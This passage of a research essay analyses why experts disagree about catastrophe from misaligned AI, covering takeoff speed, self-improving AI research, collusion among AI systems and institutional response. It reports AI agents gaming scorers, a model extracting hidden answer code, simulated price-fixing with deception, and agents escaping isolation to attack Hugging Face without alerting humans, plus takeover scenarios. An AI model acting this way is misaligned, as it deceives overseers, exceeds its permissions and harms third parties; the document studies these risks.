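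Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers dismiss the subject, but it doesn't explain why well-informed people stay two orders of magnitude apart. In the 2023 debate, sceptics who had spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could state the arguments well barely changed their estimates. In Field's survey, a short reading about AI risk also had no clear effect on people's answers.

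Selection is a problem here as well. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. People interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer, which could make concern look more common than it is. Of those who responded, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. Someone can hold both views if they think a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention, as several sceptics in the 2023 debate did.

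## Theory and trend data on sudden or gradual capability gains

The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate expected AI to displace humans in about 2045 and 2450. Those dates concern when very powerful AI arrives, but the outcome of a misaligned deployment depends more on how quickly AI abilities are rising at the time, because a faster rise leaves people fewer chances to correct the problem. In arguments about "sudden" gains, the word can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not apply to the others.

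### Three meanings of "sudden"

Sometimes "sudden" means that a developer goes in a single step from a system people can easily shut down to one nobody can stop, with no intermediate systems whose failures people could learn from. If the new system is misaligned, people may have no chance to correct it after deployment.

Others mean growth that is fast but continuous. Abilities pass through every level, so there can be warning signs, but each level is brief. The number of chances then depends on how quickly people respond compared with how quickly abilities grow.

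A wide lead, in which one system is far more capable than all the others, could happen even with slow growth if, for instance, only one company could afford enough chips. It would remove the chances to prevent catastrophe that depend on other AI systems, such as a rival's system noticing an intrusion or helping to fight it off. Suppose people would have four independent chances with that help but only two without it, and each chance has a 50% probability of success. Losing the help would raise the estimated probability of catastrophe from about 6% to 25%.

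### Growth compared with response time

Suppose society needs 12 months to notice a dangerous new ability, agree on a response and put safeguards in place. In that time, a measure of ability that doubles every 4 months grows 8-fold, and one that doubles every 7 months grows about 3.3-fold. If the doubling time fell to 2 months, the growth would be 64-fold. Safeguards designed for the system that first caused alarm would then have to work on a much more capable one.

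The table below applies this to the chances-of-correction model. It assumes that ability rises 64-fold, or six doublings, between the first system whose misbehaviour alarms people and the first one that nobody could stop. Each complete response that fits into that period counts as one chance, with a 50% probability of success. We invented these inputs and treat the chances as independent.

| How ability grows | Chances if a response takes 12 months | Estimate of catastrophe | Chances if a response takes 3 months | Estimate of catastrophe |
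|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 3 | 12.5% | 14 | 0.006% |
| Doubles every 4 months | 2 | 25% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Doubles every 2 months | 1 | 50% | 4 | 6% |
| Jumps in one step | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Moving from a 7-month to a 2-month doubling time raises the estimate about 1,000-fold if responses take three months, but only 4-fold if they take a year. The estimate of someone who trusts society to respond quickly therefore depends more on growth being gradual than the estimate of someone who expects slow responses.

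### The case for sudden gains

Soares argued for sudden capability gains in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He worries mainly about an AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition. He thinks this mostly requires very good thinking, because anyone with an internet connection can earn money anonymously and hire people for physical work, such as making RNA. In his example, an AI designs microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into every human's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once.

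Soares also thinks that small improvements in thinking can greatly increase what a system can do. In his view, an AI that gets 90% of the way through the reasoning needed to design a machine doesn't get a machine that is 90% as effective. More thinking of lower quality may not make up the difference. Soares said he could do things with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds.

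Carlsmith doubted the first of these points. Flying is sharply different from not flying, but the first aeroplanes in 1903 travelled only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. He expected that an AI that could almost build microscopic machines could already do impressive things. Soares agreed, but said that an almost finished design still wouldn't give anyone nearly enough power to make the world safe.

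Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing. He thought a model ten times larger than its predecessor might think so much better that developers would cross a wide gap in one step. But he also said it is harder to explain how an AI would gain a decisive advantage without advanced biology, microscopic machines or unlimited hacking. So they disagree partly about how much a system can achieve by thinking before it needs factories, experiments or help from many people.

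In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers must succeed on the first critical try. Their argument would apply even if AI abilities rose smoothly, because developers can only practise on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. Smooth growth would make the practice systems more like the dangerous ones, but this would help only if people had time to learn from them.

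**AI that speeds up AI research.** A separate argument for sudden gains is that AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others published in September 2026, argues that this feedback could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating the work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers.

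OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic helped write the paper, so concern about very fast growth isn't limited to critics of the companies. But Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they consider such growth far from certain. Too little computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or slow training runs could all prevent it.

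Evidence about this feedback matters less for Soares's argument. When Carlsmith asked, Soares said he neither relied on AI speeding up its own development beforehand nor ruled it out. He expected it to matter more once people had lost control of a dangerous system. He could therefore still expect a jump even if the feedback turned out to be weak.

### The case for gradual gains

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the best-known case against sudden capability gains in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already has large effects on the world. Many developers are looking for improvements, so they are unlikely to leave a huge, easy improvement untried.

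Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now, so his argument against a jump was compatible with fast growth.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues against very fast growth in AI capabilities. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a single slow part of the research process can hold back the rest. Large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller gains in performance. If he is right, AI could help with AI research for a long time without causing runaway growth.

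Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI will arrive slowly even if its abilities improve fast. Companies and governments have to find uses for a new technology, change how they work and satisfy safety rules, which can take decades. This is a reason to think a misaligned system is less likely to be deployed with real power in the near future. It is a weaker reason to expect a good outcome after that, because by then the system already has that power. An AI company can also give a system real power internally without waiting for the rest of the economy.

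Some people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe given misaligned AI depend almost entirely on whether capabilities advance suddenly or gradually. Aschenbrenner expected competition to keep most misaligned systems in check, but wrote that "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could suddenly build advanced, planning AI in a world like today's.

### Gradual gains can end in an abrupt change

Gradual growth gives people more time, but doesn't guarantee a gradual change in who would win a conflict. Let r be the strength of misaligned systems divided by the strength of the people and systems opposing them. In a simple illustrative model, the misaligned side wins with probability

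P(win) = r⁴ / (1 + r⁴)

At half the defenders' strength, the misaligned side has a 6% chance of winning. At equal strength it has 50%, and at twice their strength it has 94%. If its strength doubles every four months and the defenders' strength stays the same, its chance rises from 6% to 94% in eight months. If the defenders also double their strength every 12 months, the rise takes a year. Strength and the chance of winning both change smoothly in this model, and someone tracking only the growth of the misaligned systems would see nothing unusual in those months.

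A smaller exponent in the formula would make the change slower, so the result depends on how decisive an advantage in strength is. A moderate advantage helps little in some conflicts, but a small one may decide the outcome in others, such as gaining control of a network before anyone can disconnect it.

The change could look even more abrupt if a misaligned system behaved well until it had a good chance of succeeding. Warning shots might not help much. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that there might be only a narrow range of ability in which a system was strong enough to frighten governments into halting a profitable industry but too weak to succeed.

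Carlsmith also thought people might not correct smaller grabs for power. For example, an AI that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money could become one of many problems the world never fully deals with. In that case, people wouldn't use the many chances for correction that gradual growth in AI capabilities would give them.

Christiano's views show that someone can expect gradual growth in AI capabilities and still see serious danger. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He was describing overall risk, so his statement doesn't tell us how likely he thinks catastrophe is if AI is misaligned.

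### What the trend data show

METR tests AI models on tasks that people have also done, and grades each task by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results.

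A steady doubling in task length is evidence for fast continuous growth and some evidence against jumps, at least on the tasks METR uses. It is only weak evidence against Soares's main claim, that a small gain in thinking could make a huge difference to what a system can do in the world, because a smooth curve of task lengths doesn't test that. A doubling in task length also needn't mean a doubling in power, so we can't put METR's four-month doubling time directly into the response-time table.

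In November 2026, METR published new results on abilities that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

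Cheating makes the time horizons less reliable. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested using the same basic setup.

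Results from real work give more support to people who expect gradual change. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, and much more slowly than in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because these are easy to mark right or wrong. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend, though, and the comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic.

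From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

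This is some of the most direct evidence that AI's help with AI research is speeding up progress. If the same acceleration applied to a measure that had doubled every four months, it would now double every two, and would grow 64-fold instead of 8-fold during a response that took 12 months. But the index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow.

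Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident. Its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

The results also show that a jump can be hard to distinguish from faster growth. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Including unreleased models makes the acceleration visible. Even if the step were real, it would be a rise in an index of test results, which is much less than a jump to a system that nobody can stop.

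### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI can speed up research without setting off a runaway process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. It uses "intelligence explosion" only for the case in which abilities would become infinite in a finite time.

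Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms let developers get more ability from the same computing power, and more capable AI then helps them find better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the links gives the strength of the loop:

loop strength = return to research × research gain per index point × index points from better algorithms

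The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last link at about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds around 4.5 points to the index. The acceleration sustains itself if the loop strength is above 1, which requires each extra point to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

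Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient and AI gains 4.5 points. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, productivity nearly doubles, which is about enough to double efficiency again. If each point raises it by 9%, productivity rises by only about half, and each round of improvement adds less than the one before.

The 9% is their rough estimate of the real figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. This gives a loop strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

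That result narrowly favours people who doubt that a runaway process has started. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the figure has been rising. If the full fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

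The estimate is also compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic. With a loop strength of 0.56, each 1% of progress leads to another 0.56%, then about 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still roughly double the speed of progress, as long as people keep adding researchers and chips at the usual rate. That doubling would matter to a government that needs a year to respond.

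Trend data may not reveal when AI improvements start to amplify one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this threshold by comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without it. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay smooth.

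Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of research more than others, producing spurts of progress that then run out. Suppose training a model has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls to 55% of the original, and even unlimited progress on that part could only halve it unless AI also improved the other part. Shortages of chips for experiments, good data or human judgement could also slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

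They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from broad ones that matter across the economy. An acceleration could stay mostly in mathematics and software, where computers can check the answers. METR's November results and Naam's comparison are both consistent with this. If the loop speeds up only narrow abilities, a misaligned system may still lack the strategic judgement or persuasive skill it needs to take power, which would leave people more time. Lacking those skills would matter less if the system could do most of what it needs through software, for example by breaking into computers. A narrow system might also discover better ways of learning that quickly spread the gains to other abilities.

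Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI capabilities can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each generation of AI takes to build the next rapidly approaches zero. Suppose the first generation takes six months to build the second, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into 12 months. That can't happen if a training run always takes at least a month. However, capabilities that doubled every month would still grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so ruling out infinite growth does little to reassure someone worried about having too little time to respond.

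### Leads over other developers

Faster growth can turn an ordinary lead into a wide one. If abilities double every four months, a developer three months ahead has systems about 1.7 times as capable as its rivals' on the same measure. If abilities double every month, the same three-month lead makes its systems eight times as capable. Cunningham et al. and the GovAI paper both warn that modest leads could grow into large differences in power.

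Like Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith thought an AI could gain a decisive advantage without appearing suddenly in someone's garage. He found it plausible, across a range of growth speeds, that someone with a realistic lead could use advanced AI to extend it in science, strategy and AI research. If the leading system were misaligned, other systems might then be too weak to help.

METR's findings at Anthropic cover only one company, so they don't settle this. If all the top companies sped up equally, their leads in months would stay the same, but the differences in ability would grow. Those differences might shrink if slower companies could copy the leader's methods. Comparing released models can also be misleading, because companies keep more powerful ones for internal use.

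### How much of the gap speed could explain

In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would speed up threefold by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8%, so the two groups differed by a factor of only 2.5.

Suppose a misaligned deployment leads to catastrophe 50% of the time if growth is very fast and 0.1% of the time if it is slow. Someone who gives fast growth a 20% chance gets an estimate of 10%, and someone who gives it 8% gets 4%, a difference of only about 2.5 times. To reach an estimate of 0.2%, a sceptic who accepted the same 50% and 0.1% figures would have to be 99.8% sure that growth will be slow.

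Few people could justify being almost sure that capabilities will grow slowly, given the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. A sceptic with a very low estimate of catastrophe given misaligned AI therefore probably also believes that people would usually stop a misaligned system even if growth were fast. Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe has to explain why people would fail to stop the system even if growth were slow, or be almost sure that growth won't be slow.

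## Whether misaligned systems would act together

Someone who is nearly certain that deploying misaligned AI would lead to catastrophe may expect people to face many misaligned systems at once. A single misaligned system among a hundred trustworthy ones would have to hide from all the others and overcome them if they noticed it. If most of the hundred are misaligned and work together, people can't rely on the systems they would use to detect an attack or fight it off. Safeguards that look separate would then fail for the same reason.

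### How many systems could become one problem

A developer trains one model and runs thousands of copies of it, so if the model has a wrong goal, every copy has it. Closely related models, such as a successor trained on the model's output, may have it too. Copies can behave alike without negotiating, because each is likely to make the same choice in the same situation. But copies can still compete if, for example, each aims to raise its own test score and only one can win.

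Misaligned systems with different goals might bargain to help each other because each expects to gain. Suppose two systems each have a 10% chance of taking control alone and a 60% chance together. If they would split control evenly, each can expect a 30% share from cooperating, three times what it could expect alone. The bargain fails if one expects the other to report it, or to take everything once people can no longer intervene.

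People can also lose control without any agreement between systems. Suppose that each year a misaligned system takes over 1% of the decisions that people still make. After 20 years, people would still make 82% of the original decisions. With ten such systems, people would make only 13%, even if none of the ten had detected the others.

### Ten systems

If ten equally powerful systems each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, and their flaws are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is misaligned. Given at least one misaligned system, the chance of six or more is about 0.02%. If the flaws are fully shared, the chance that at least one is misaligned falls to 10%, but in that case all ten are.

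Reality probably lies between these extremes. In the table, r is the probability that a common cause determines whether all ten systems are misaligned. Otherwise, each system's flaws are independent of the others'.

| Probability of a common cause (r) | At least one misaligned | Six or more misaligned, given at least one | Six or more misaligned, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0.02% | 0.015% |
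| 0.1 | 60% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 13% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Going from independent to fully shared flaws raises the chance of catastrophe given misaligned deployment about 4,400-fold, but raises the overall chance only about 680-fold, because shared flaws make misaligned deployments rarer as well as more dangerous. Two people who disagree only about how far flaws are shared will therefore disagree more about the conditional chance than about the overall one.

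Suppose catastrophe occurs if and only if a majority of the systems are misaligned. A sceptic whose conditional estimate is 0.2% must then believe that r is at most about 0.01. At higher values of r, disagreement about it matters less. Conditional estimates based on r = 0.1 and r = 0.5 differ by a factor of only eight.

The example leaves out differences in power. If one system has 60% of the total power and the other nine share the rest, misaligned systems hold most of the power whenever the most powerful system is misaligned. Given that at least one system is misaligned, there is a 15% chance that the most powerful one is, even if flaws are independent. Concentrating power in one system can therefore be nearly as dangerous as having many systems with the same flaws.

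A majority also isn't always the right threshold. One system might do irreversible damage alone, for instance by helping to make a pathogen. But six misaligned systems with six different goals might spend much of their effort fighting one another. A trustworthy majority helps only if people can tell which systems to trust and are willing to let them act. Levinstein wanted Carlsmith's report to pay more attention to this balance between aligned and misaligned systems.

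### The argument about rivalry

Aschenbrenner thought a central question was whether AI systems would fail in a correlated way and deceive people together. He argued that if people hand over power gradually to many systems, those systems would have to collaborate from the beginning, and any one of them would have many chances to slip up or betray the others. He gave the example of American and Chinese military AI. Each side would build its systems to defend against the other's and would have strong reasons to make sure they did. He thought the two sides' systems would cooperate instead only if something failed in an extreme way.

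Carlsmith replied that correlated misalignment, correlated deception and active collaboration are different. He found correlated misalignment very plausible, because it depends on how much progress the world has made on alignment. If nobody knows how to align powerful systems, everyone who builds one will probably build a misaligned one. A partial solution might not help if it worked only on weaker systems, or if it made aligned systems too expensive to compete.

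Carlsmith expected a lot of deception if many systems were misaligned, but he didn't expect all of them to coordinate it from the start. His argument didn't require them to collaborate, since the click-maximising systems in his example disempower humans while competing with one another.

He was also less confident that people could make one misaligned system fight another. Its owners would want to give it more resources and freedom to act so that it could win, and they would have to control its opportunities and incentives well enough to be happy with the result. He thought this kind of control was closely related to the alignment problem itself. He thought rewarding systems for exposing one another was worth trying but would be a temporary fix at best.

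Still, Carlsmith found the prospect of rivalry somewhat reassuring. If AI abilities rose slowly and many groups had powerful systems, he expected complicated trade and bargaining between humans and misaligned systems that weren't yet overwhelmingly powerful, rather than a single bloc of AI systems lined up against humanity.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objects to picturing very advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people can readily prevent collusion among AI systems that answer questions. They could then use systems they don't trust to work on safety and to check one another's answers. The more the systems differ in knowledge, abilities and roles, the harder it is for them to collude.

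Adding AI systems protects people from a plot only if the new systems might decide differently from the others. Suppose 20 systems consider a plot against their developers, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The plot stays secret 36% of the time, compared with about 0.004% for 200 systems. But if the 200 are copies that all make the same decision, the plot stays secret 95% of the time.

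The usual reply is that systems much more intelligent than people would find ways to cooperate that their designers hadn't thought of. Even two systems with completely different goals might both benefit from removing human control and then tossing a coin to decide which one takes over, since people might otherwise switch them both off. They might also be able to predict each other's behaviour well enough to trust a deal, which people couldn't join because they couldn't predict either system.

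This reply doesn't show that misaligned systems would choose each other as allies. A misaligned system might expect better terms from people, or see a risk that its partner would turn on it later. Whether systems collude may also depend on how they are set up. Some people who accept Drexler's argument against collusion in large, varied groups still expect it when only two very capable systems are set against each other, as in proposals where two AIs debate in front of a human judge.

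Soares mainly worries that a single system could take over the world without colluding with others. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith asked whether he imagined one system doing this fairly easily while everyone else was also improving their AI and trying to defend themselves. Soares answered that the case for such a decisive advantage seemed open-and-shut to him. If he is right, rivals can protect people only if they reach the same level of ability at nearly the same time and then use it for that purpose.

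*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes how AI systems of similar strength might cooperate despite being rivals. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned. They negotiate what looks like a peace treaty and design a joint successor that serves their own goals instead of those of the two governments. The scenario shows how a bargain between rival systems could threaten both countries, but it provides no evidence that real systems would behave this way.

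Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a correlated failure in which AI systems act at the same time without agreeing to, because they all respond to the same crisis. He imagines a world that relies on many AI systems, some of which seek influence but behave well while doing so benefits them. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster then causes a few of them to fail. Their failures make conditions more unusual for the rest, which fail in turn, until people can't recover control.

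### Experiments on shared errors and collusion

Language models from different developers make the same mistakes more often than independent systems would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

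This is evidence against treating ten developers' systems as ten independent draws, but much weaker evidence that the systems would share a dangerous goal. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is plausible, or because they learned from the same web pages, without having similar goals. We therefore can't use the 60% as a value for r in the table.

Evidence of shared tendencies is stronger for models built on the same base model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, even after the researchers filtered out anything that referred to it. Misaligned tendencies spread in the same way. The effect didn't appear when the two models started from different base models. A flaw could therefore spread within one developer's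 family of models through data that looks harmless, without affecting another developer's models.

Experiments on collusion mostly involve trade. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. This resembles accumulated harm more than a bargain, since the models did not need to discuss an agreement.

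A more explicit case came in February 2026 from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses. It reported that Claude Opus 4.6 recruited competing agents into a price-fixing arrangement and also misled competitors about where to buy stock cheaply. Agents with conflicting interests can evidently strike deals, but they can also cheat one another, so the result gives some support to both sides. Price-fixing in a simulated business also differs greatly from a joint attempt to take power, in which agents would have far more to gain, and far more to lose if betrayed.

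### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation between AI agents happened during a test of hacking ability, not an experiment on collusion. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages. Some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published that August with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

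About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. These agents weren't a random sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Many had found the board while looking for ways to cheat, usually because their task was impossible.

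The agents were trying to get passing scores and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but only 25 were following another agent's assignment and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One carried on with the reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it."

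The agents divided up the work, set up mailboxes and agreed on signals for vetoing or pausing an action. Some began signing their messages after one accidentally impersonated another. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

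Their coordination also failed in ordinary ways. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Much of the project was also based on a shared mistake. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist. Shared errors can therefore weaken a group of AI systems as well as unite it.

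Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Recruiters favoured agents near the end of their computing budgets and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. Many volunteers had little to lose because they thought they had already missed their chance of a passing score, but one agreed to end its run with a very large budget left. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing, and found only a few explicit trades.

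One agent concluded that the attack was malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. However, no agent tried to alert a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it.

That matters for any plan that relies on AI systems to expose one another. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none of them would is less than one in 100,000. So either each agent's chance of reporting was far below 1%, or their decisions weren't independent. Unwillingness doesn't fully explain the low number, because some agents that thought about reporting saw no way to do it. Developers might get a different result if they gave agents an easy way to report and trained them to use it.

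These findings have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Would systems with different goals do the same?

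About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model. The incident is therefore good evidence that copies and closely related models can start cooperating quickly without anyone telling them to. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context. They suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. Systems from different developers might find it harder to understand one another, and harder still to do so without people noticing.

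The agents also had little reason to compete. Each had its own task, but a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them, and one agent's success didn't reduce another's score. They didn't have to agree on how to divide their gains, whereas two misaligned systems with different plans for the world would. The agents made few explicit trades, which fits this, because agents that want the same thing have little need to bargain.

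The sacrifices are harder to explain by shared interest alone, since an agent that ended its run couldn't benefit from what the others learned. If the agents had a general tendency to help other AI systems, it might extend to systems with different goals. But an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations. They may have applied that training where nobody wanted it, or treated messages on the board as instructions. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose.

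A better test would use models from several developers, set tasks in which one agent's success prevents another's, and give every agent a simple way to report the others. If the agents still worked together against their instructions, Aschenbrenner's and Drexler's arguments would be seriously weakened. If they regularly reported one another, people who expect AI systems to act together would have to explain why more capable systems would behave differently.

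Until someone runs such a test, the incident's effect on a conditional estimate should depend on how many developers have systems of similar strength. If one company's model is far ahead of the rest, cooperation between its copies may be enough for a takeover, and the incident makes that cooperation more plausible. If five companies have comparable models, a pessimist also has to argue that all five models share a flaw, that they would make a deal with each other, or that people would lose control while the systems were still competing. The incident provides little evidence for any of these.

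## How well institutions would respond

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. How it used those chances is evidence of how well companies and governments would respond to a misaligned system with real power. "Institutional strength" is hard to estimate as a single quantity, because an organisation can detect a problem within minutes and then do nothing for weeks.

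### What a response requires

People have to notice the problem, report it to somebody with authority, decide to act, have the power to act, and keep the fix in place. The table shows how an optimist and a pessimist might judge these steps. We invented the figures, and each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 98%: developers monitor their systems, and victims notice harm | 70%: a capable system hides what it is doing |
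| Report it | 99%: bad news travels fast | 70%: staff don't see why it matters, or fear the consequences |
| Decide to act | 95%: nobody wants to be responsible for a disaster | 40%: stopping costs money and helps competitors |
| Have the power to act | 98%: people control the chips, electricity and networks | 60%: the system has made copies, or too much depends on it |
| Keep the fix in place | 97%: laws and audits outlast the initial alarm | 50%: competition wears the fix away, or a better system gets around it |

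Multiplying the probabilities that each step works gives a single response an 88% chance of success on the optimist's figures and 6% on the pessimist's. If people get three independent opportunities to respond, the chance that all three fail is about 0.2% for the optimist and 83% for the pessimist. Their estimates of catastrophe therefore differ more than 400-fold, even though the pessimist thinks most of the steps will probably go well. The optimist's estimate requires every step to work about 97% of the time.

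An institution's power to act depends partly on the system it is trying to correct. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of Carlsmith's report, correcting misaligned systems after deployment seems to require people to have power at least comparable to that of the systems. A fix that works at one level of ability must keep working as systems improve. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares each change in a system's abilities, uses or permissions to another roll of the dice. It recommends emergency plans that are easy to carry out, because incidents may escalate quickly.

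Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that even conflicts between smaller powers could make a loss of control harder to observe, trace to its source and stop. They also expect that such conflicts could push governments to deploy AI hastily. They call this the most speculative part of their work and don't put numbers on it.

### Whether a warning would come

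Much of the optimism about institutions depends on warning shots. One of Carlsmith's reviewers, an anonymous software engineer, expected warning shots to prompt corrections, while another, Kokotajlo, thought suitable ones might never happen.

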